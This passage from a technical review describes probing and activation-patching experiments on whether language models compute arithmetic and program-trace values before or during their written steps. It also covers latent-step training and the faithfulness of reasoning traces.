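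*Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, an earlier version of the paper first posted in 2024, concluded instead that the models had solved subproblems with one operation before the written steps began. The difference may be due to how the 2026 version separates its training and test problems, with an expression such as 2 + 3 appearing in only one of the two sets. Only 110 sums and differences of two digits have a single-digit result, so without this rule a probe could memorise that 2 + 3 goes with 5, even if the hidden state contained only the expression. If the earlier probes were trained without the rule, some of their success may have been memorisation. A probe trained under the rule may also miss some values, if the model encodes a 5 from 2 + 3 a little differently from a 5 from 9 − 4.

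A model also seems to compute more while reading a problem when it won't write out the steps afterward, though this comparison was run on only one model, Qwen2.5-7B. When the solved examples showed only the final answer, its early accuracy rose from 50.5% to 69.1% for B and from 17.9% to 40.8% for A. It answered 77.8% of the problems correctly this way, and all of them when it wrote the steps.

Another set of problems included a variable, C, that the answer didn't depend on. Kudo and colleagues found that probes never recovered C with more than 44% accuracy and suggest that the model may skip values it doesn't need. Before the written steps, though, the probes recovered C about as well as B, which the answer did need (43.7% against 47.7%). During the steps, accuracy rose to 100% for B and fell to 23.7% for C. The model therefore seems to treat the equations for B and C alike on first reading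 and then to compute in full only the one it writes out.

### What the next written value depends on

Kudo and colleagues also tested which hidden states the answer depends on by patching activations between pairs of problems, one equation and four layers at a time, while keeping the written text fixed up to the token they were testing. In Qwen2.5-7B, copying states from the written steps could change the final answer to the other problem's answer, but copying states from the question had little effect.

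The 5 in `B = 5` depended on the equation `B = 2 + 3` that the model had just repeated, but hardly at all on the same equation in the question. The 5 in `A = 1 + 5` depended on the written result `B = 5` and not on the sum before it. The model was therefore reading its earlier result back from the text instead of recalculating it, as the mechanism in the five-line program predicts. In other model families, the 5 in `B = 5` also depended weakly on the question.

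The written steps in this experiment repeat every equation before solving it, so the numbers for each step are always nearby and the model has little need for anything it worked out earlier. Patching the question might matter more in a trace that lists only results, as program traces often do. Because the text was fixed, the experiment also can't show whether the first reading influences which steps the model writes, and the paper doesn't address that question.

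### Extra steps without text

Liang and Pan studied a three-layer transformer that gets extra forward passes without writing text, by feeding vectors back to itself in six latent steps. They trained it with CODI, a method that teaches the same network to write every intermediate value as text in one task and to answer after only the latent steps in another. An added loss term pulls the hidden state just before the answer in the second task towards the corresponding state in the first.

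Each problem starts with a number and repeatedly multiplies by the next input and adds 1, modulo 50. On problems with two or three hops, probes and the logit lens found every intermediate value in the model, mostly in the latent steps. On problems with four or more hops, they found only the last one or two, even when there were 31 hops. Varying the number of latent steps between 1 and 20 didn't reliably make the missing values detectable.

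Even in the two-hop problems, the latent steps carried only part of the calculation. The last input went directly from the question to the answer position, where the model combined it with the intermediate value. When Liang and Pan let the answer position read only one latent step, accuracy was 87% with the first step, 97% with the second and 28% with the sixth.

They attribute the missing values to the arithmetic. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 can give only five different results, so a problem with such a step loses most of the information about what came before. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 give the same result for some different inputs. The model can then often find the answer from the last few inputs and a rough summary of the rest. If the modulus is prime, different inputs always give different results, so every step matters. The late intermediate values disappeared from the latent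 steps with prime moduli too.

The table compares this model with two others of the same size, one that writes every intermediate value and one that answers immediately, on problems of up to 31 hops.

| Modulus | Written steps | Latent steps | No steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 100% | 8.67% | 5.44% |
| 43 (prime) | 28.66% | 8.59% | 5.31% |
| 47 (prime) | 90.85% | 8.31% | 2.08% |
| 48 | 100% | 91.07% | 45.62% |
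| 50 | 100% | 43.95% | 25.81% |

Latent steps helped with every modulus, but with prime moduli the model was still wrong more than 90% of the time. Part of the gap between written and latent steps comes from the number of steps, because the model that writes gets a new step for every intermediate value, while the latent model gets a fixed number. The low score for written steps with modulus 43 doesn't fit this explanation and may come from a training run that got stuck. To test whether the pattern depends on modular arithmetic, Liang and Pan built a second task from arbitrary functions on a small set of states. With functions that merge states, only the last intermediate value could again be decoded on long problems, and when no function merged states, even that value could no longer be decoded.

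### Whether the trace is a record of the computation

A program trace is easy to check, because an interpreter can run the same code. A model can give the right answer after writing a wrong trace. In Armengol-Estapé and colleagues' tests on the nested-loop functions, the best compact scratchpad, which also stepped into the functions that each program called, got 80.6% of outputs right, but only 74.2% by a stricter measure that apparently requires the steps to be right as well. About one correct answer in twelve therefore followed a faulty trace, though some of the faults may have been in variables that didn't affect the output.

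To test whether the model relied on the trace, an experimenter could change the written `b = 8` to `b = 9` in the five-line program and let the model continue. A model that works from the trace would then print 11, while one that had already worked out the answer from the code would print 10. In Kudo and colleagues' patching experiments on the arithmetic problems, the final answer depended strongly on the written steps and only slightly on the question, which suggests that the model worked from the trace.

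Studies of other tasks have found that answers depend less on the written reasoning. Kudo and colleagues cite two from 2024, by Paul and colleagues and by Bentham and colleagues, that altered the reasoning and concluded that the answers did not follow it closely enough to call it faithful. Kudo and colleagues also cite a 2025 post by Kyle Cox, who could predict a model's final answer from its hidden state at the end of the question, before any reasoning. This worked for tasks a model can answer from memory, such as judging statements about sports, but poorly for a logical deduction task.

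The difference is probably whether the model needs the written steps. If a program only passes a constant through two functions, a model can often give the result directly and may not use a trace it wrote before answering. A model can't compute a 600-line Collatz run in one pass, so unless it remembers the answer, it has to rely on the values it writes along the way.

The dynamic scratchpad makes this dependence stricter because each prompt contains only the program, the input and the current state. Nothing else the model worked out in earlier steps can reach the next one. With a plain scratchpad, later passes can also attend to the hidden states computed for the earlier text, which may contain information that the text does not. Neither format shows what happens between two written states. Line-n can skip up to nine states at a time, and only probes and patching could show whether the model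 computed them.
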